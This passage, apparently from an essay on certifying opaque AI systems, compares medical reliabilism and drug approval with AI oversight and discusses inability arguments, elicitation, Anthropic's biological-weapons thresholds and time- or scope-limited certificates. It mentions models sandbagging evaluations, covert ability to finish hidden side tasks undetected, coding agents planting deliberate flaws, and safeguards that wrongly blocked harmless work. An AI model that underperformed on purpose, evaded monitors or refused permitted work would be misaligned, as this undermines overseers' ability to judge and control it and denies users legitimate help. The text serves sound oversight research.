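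The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply similar reasoning to medical AI, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe an opaque system's diagnosis if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. This evidence can come from validation, checks that small changes do not disrupt the results, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in the diagnosis does not determine what the doctor should do.

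Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect AI systems to surpass doctors in accuracy. Unless other considerations outweighed it, doctors would then have an obligation to align their verdicts with those of systems they cannot understand. Critics of this emphasis on accuracy reply that patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output correctly, so a less accurate system that doctors understand may sometimes do more good.

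One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered those patients. The network was reliable for predicting deaths under existing care, but not for choosing that care. An overseer could discover this without understanding the network's weights, but would have to know what the training data recorded.

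Under reliabilism, the overseer therefore needs to know how reliable a system is for a stated use, rather than how it works. This is often practical for a diagnostic system. If it reads 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen scans correctly, the overseer can estimate its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. Using the same approach to show that the coding agent meets its limit of one deliberate flaw in a million tasks takes millions of tasks without a deliberate flaw, and reliabilism does not reduce that number.

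### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug trial recruits people with the disease the drug is meant to treat, though patients in ordinary clinics often differ from trial participants in age or have other illnesses. The coding agent's inputs can vary far more, and some may come from people trying to mislead it.

A drug molecule also does not react to being studied, but patients and doctors do, so researchers often hide from both who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. To blind a language model in the same way, an overseer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work. Evidence about aspirin keeps accumulating because the molecule is the same as it was a century ago, while an AI developer may replace a model within weeks.

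Regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, because a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients suffered could still affect one patient in 1,000. AI developers can likewise watch for harm after release. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

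Such tracking works best for harm that people notice and that stays small enough to serve as a warning. A patient can report a rash, but nobody reports a security flaw that a coding agent has hidden well until an attacker uses it. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on an opaque system whose errors are frequent and visible, such as a classifier for medical images. It gives little support for a claim that an agent never deliberately causes rare, hidden harm.

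### The inability argument

An overseer who can show that a model is unable to do a certain harm does not need to know whether it would want to. This reasoning has five premises:

1. To cause the harm, the model or someone using it must complete one of a known list of dangerous tasks.
2. Any model that could complete one of these tasks could also complete a certain test task.
3. If the model could complete the test task, the evaluators would have got it to do so.
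4. The evaluators did not get it to do so.
5. Nothing will raise the model's abilities while the certificate is in force.

The test result shows only that the evaluators failed. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the first three premises as assumptions that developers should have to state and justify, and that third-party experts should review. It argues that regulators should be able to stop development if a developer cannot justify them.

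The list of dangerous tasks has to include routes the evaluators have not thought of. The test task also has to be necessary for the harm, not just similar to it. Suppose evaluators want to show that a model cannot break into a bank's network, and they test whether it can find flaws in the bank's software. A model that fails this test might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

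Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or further training. Its results can change greatly while the model stays the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% was a correct lower bound on the model's ability, since a model that completes a task can do it. The inability argument needs an upper bound, and failures provide one only if the overseer has reason to believe that nobody could have elicited better results.

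How good the elicitation has to be depends on who might cause the harm. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the people who might misuse the model. A developer can give evaluators a large advantage by letting them fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished model. But that advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, so the claim about the model's ability depends partly on the developer's computer security.

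If the model itself might act against its developers, evaluators would have to find the limit of what it can do, not just outdo human attackers. They could miss that limit because the model might use its abilities better than they can or deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning on correct answers can expose hidden ability, as the sandbagging audit at UK AISI showed, but only where people have those answers. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse, but saw no way to justify it for models acting on their own.

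### Anthropic's judgements about biological weapons

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards. Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of ability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

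Anthropic no longer relies on the inability argument for CB-1. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that it is difficult to be sure whether a model has reached this level. The company therefore treats its recent models as if they had, and relies on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. This requires less knowledge of the model, because wrongly assuming that a model has reached CB-1 makes it less useful but no more dangerous. The overseer instead needs evidence about the safeguards.

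One laboratory trial is only weak evidence that Anthropic is being too cautious. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would find a significant difference less than half the time. The result is evidence against a very large effect of those older models on novices, but it has little bearing on what current models could do for specialists.

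Anthropic still makes an inability argument for CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, it asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. The experts and other testers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and doses that the model had guessed. The model rarely produced new ideas, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the missing specialists.

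Other results for Mythos 5.1 suggest the opposite. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. All five worked with the model and with people skilled in using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that, in this exercise, the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise.

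The weaknesses that count against CB-2 may also be partly due to elicitation. Mythos 5.1 tended to start with overly optimistic plans but revised them readily when a user challenged them. Users with enough expertise to challenge the plans got better results, and a second AI model that criticised every plan might provide some of the same benefit. Most participants in these exercises used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because the finished model would have refused many of the requests. Anthropic notes that the weaknesses may be more pronounced in the earlier version. If so, the tests underestimated the model it released.

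Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had been evidence against Mythos 5.1 reaching CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

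Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2, but asked what result would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His question matters most to an outside overseer. If Anthropic had stated in advance that a feasibility score of 6, say, would count as CB-2, others could check its judgement against the results instead of having to trust its overall impression.

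### Why inability becomes harder to show

The same uncertainty about elicitation weakens the argument more as a model improves. Suppose an overseer believes that better tools could at most triple a model's success rate on a dangerous task. If the model succeeds 5% of the time in tests, the overseer can conclude that its true limit is at most 15%. If it succeeds 40% of the time, tripling would take it past 100%, so the tests can't rule out even a perfect success rate.

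One sign that Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its AI progress. In September it reported no such doubling. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for evidence on a related question, whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. It used five tasks and had ten business days of access through a query interface. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. When an estimate is this close to the limit, an overseer cannot be confident which side the true value is on.

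Arguments about models that might act against their developers also rely partly on inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its argument about misalignment from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale. Less than a month later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. As the claim of inability weakens, the argument has to rely more on its other support, including evidence about the models' alignment.

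The inability argument fails for the coding agent because anything that can write a working program can also write an insecure one, and current agents often do so by accident. An overseer could make the narrower claim that the agent cannot write a deliberate flaw that gets past the company's reviewers. This could be true of a weak model, but by using one the company would give up much of what makes current agents useful.

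### Certificates with limits

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. An overseer can restrict a certificate for the coding agent in a similar way:

| Restriction | Example | What the overseer no longer needs to know | Cost | What voids the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Internal reporting tools only | How the agent handles code that outsiders can attack | People must write the code for customers | Someone copies the code into a product |
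| Permissions | One project, no passwords | How the agent would act with wider access | It cannot make changes across projects | The company grants a new permission |
| Time | The next 1,000 tasks | How it will handle next year's work | Repeated testing and approval | The agent completes its last permitted task |
| Version | One model with fixed tools, instructions and safeguards | How later changes affect it | The company has to wait for improvements | Any of these parts changes |

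A flaw in an internal reporting tool usually does less harm than one in a product, so the company might accept one deliberate flaw in 10,000 tasks instead of one in a million. The overseer would then need about 30,000 test tasks with no deliberate flaws. But someone has to keep the agent to its approved use, and their method of doing so will sometimes fail.

Such mistakes can block harmless work. Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analysing RNA data, describes in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026) asking Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the program in another programming language. Anthropic's safeguards immediately blocked the request, although it was harmless, and offered to pass it to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced such blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology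 and toxicology that could also help people cause harm.

Restrictions can also make a system worse at tasks they are not meant to affect. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench because of its cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When the safeguards block a request, another model can take over, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on this substitute. A certificate for a restricted system therefore has to cover the substitute too.

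An overseer can also restrict who uses a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the same model with fewer safeguards. For these organisations, the overseer needs less evidence about how the model responds to malicious requests and more about the applicants. Limiting the coding agent to the company's own staff prevents many attempts to manipulate it, but not those hidden in code or documents that staff ask it to read.

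Limits on what a system can reach work whatever its aims, but they do not make it trustworthy within those limits.

Requiring human review can slow a coding agent's work more than any other restriction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 1,700 hours to read the result. If the certificate requires a person to read every line, most of the time saved is lost. But the overseer then needs to know less about the agent, because a claim about what reaches customers can be based partly on the reviewers' measured ability to catch flaws.

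A certificate with a shorter time limit covers fewer tasks, and the required testing falls in proportion. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of at least one deliberate flaw before the certificate expires. The agent must then complete about 60 test tasks without a deliberate flaw for every task covered, which means 60 million for a year with a million tasks, but only 60,000 for the next 1,000 tasks. This reduction is real only if the company stops to reassess the agent when the certificate expires. If it approves twelve such periods in a row, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall chance of at least one rises to 46%.

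A certificate that expires soon also limits how long an unforeseen trigger, such as a new customer's name, can cause harm before the overseer must re-examine the system.

Developers often assess a new version by comparing it with one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic points out that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves work if the earlier judgement was sound and the comparison covers the abilities that matter. But small increases can add up without any single comparison showing a large jump. If each version were 10% more capable than the one before, the eighth new version would be more than twice as capable as the original. The overseer should therefore also compare every version with a fixed limit.

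Naming the model version in a certificate is not enough, because a developer can change the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some harmless and some dangerous. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This made the model more useful, but a similar change in how it handled dangerous prompts would have invalidated any certificate based on the earlier results.

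An inability claim can lose its support even if the developer changes nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 5% to 71% without any change to the model, because people outside OpenAI found better ways to use it. A certificate based on inability should therefore lapse when anyone publishes a much better way of using the model for the dangerous task. Somebody has to watch for such methods and have the authority to withdraw the certificate.
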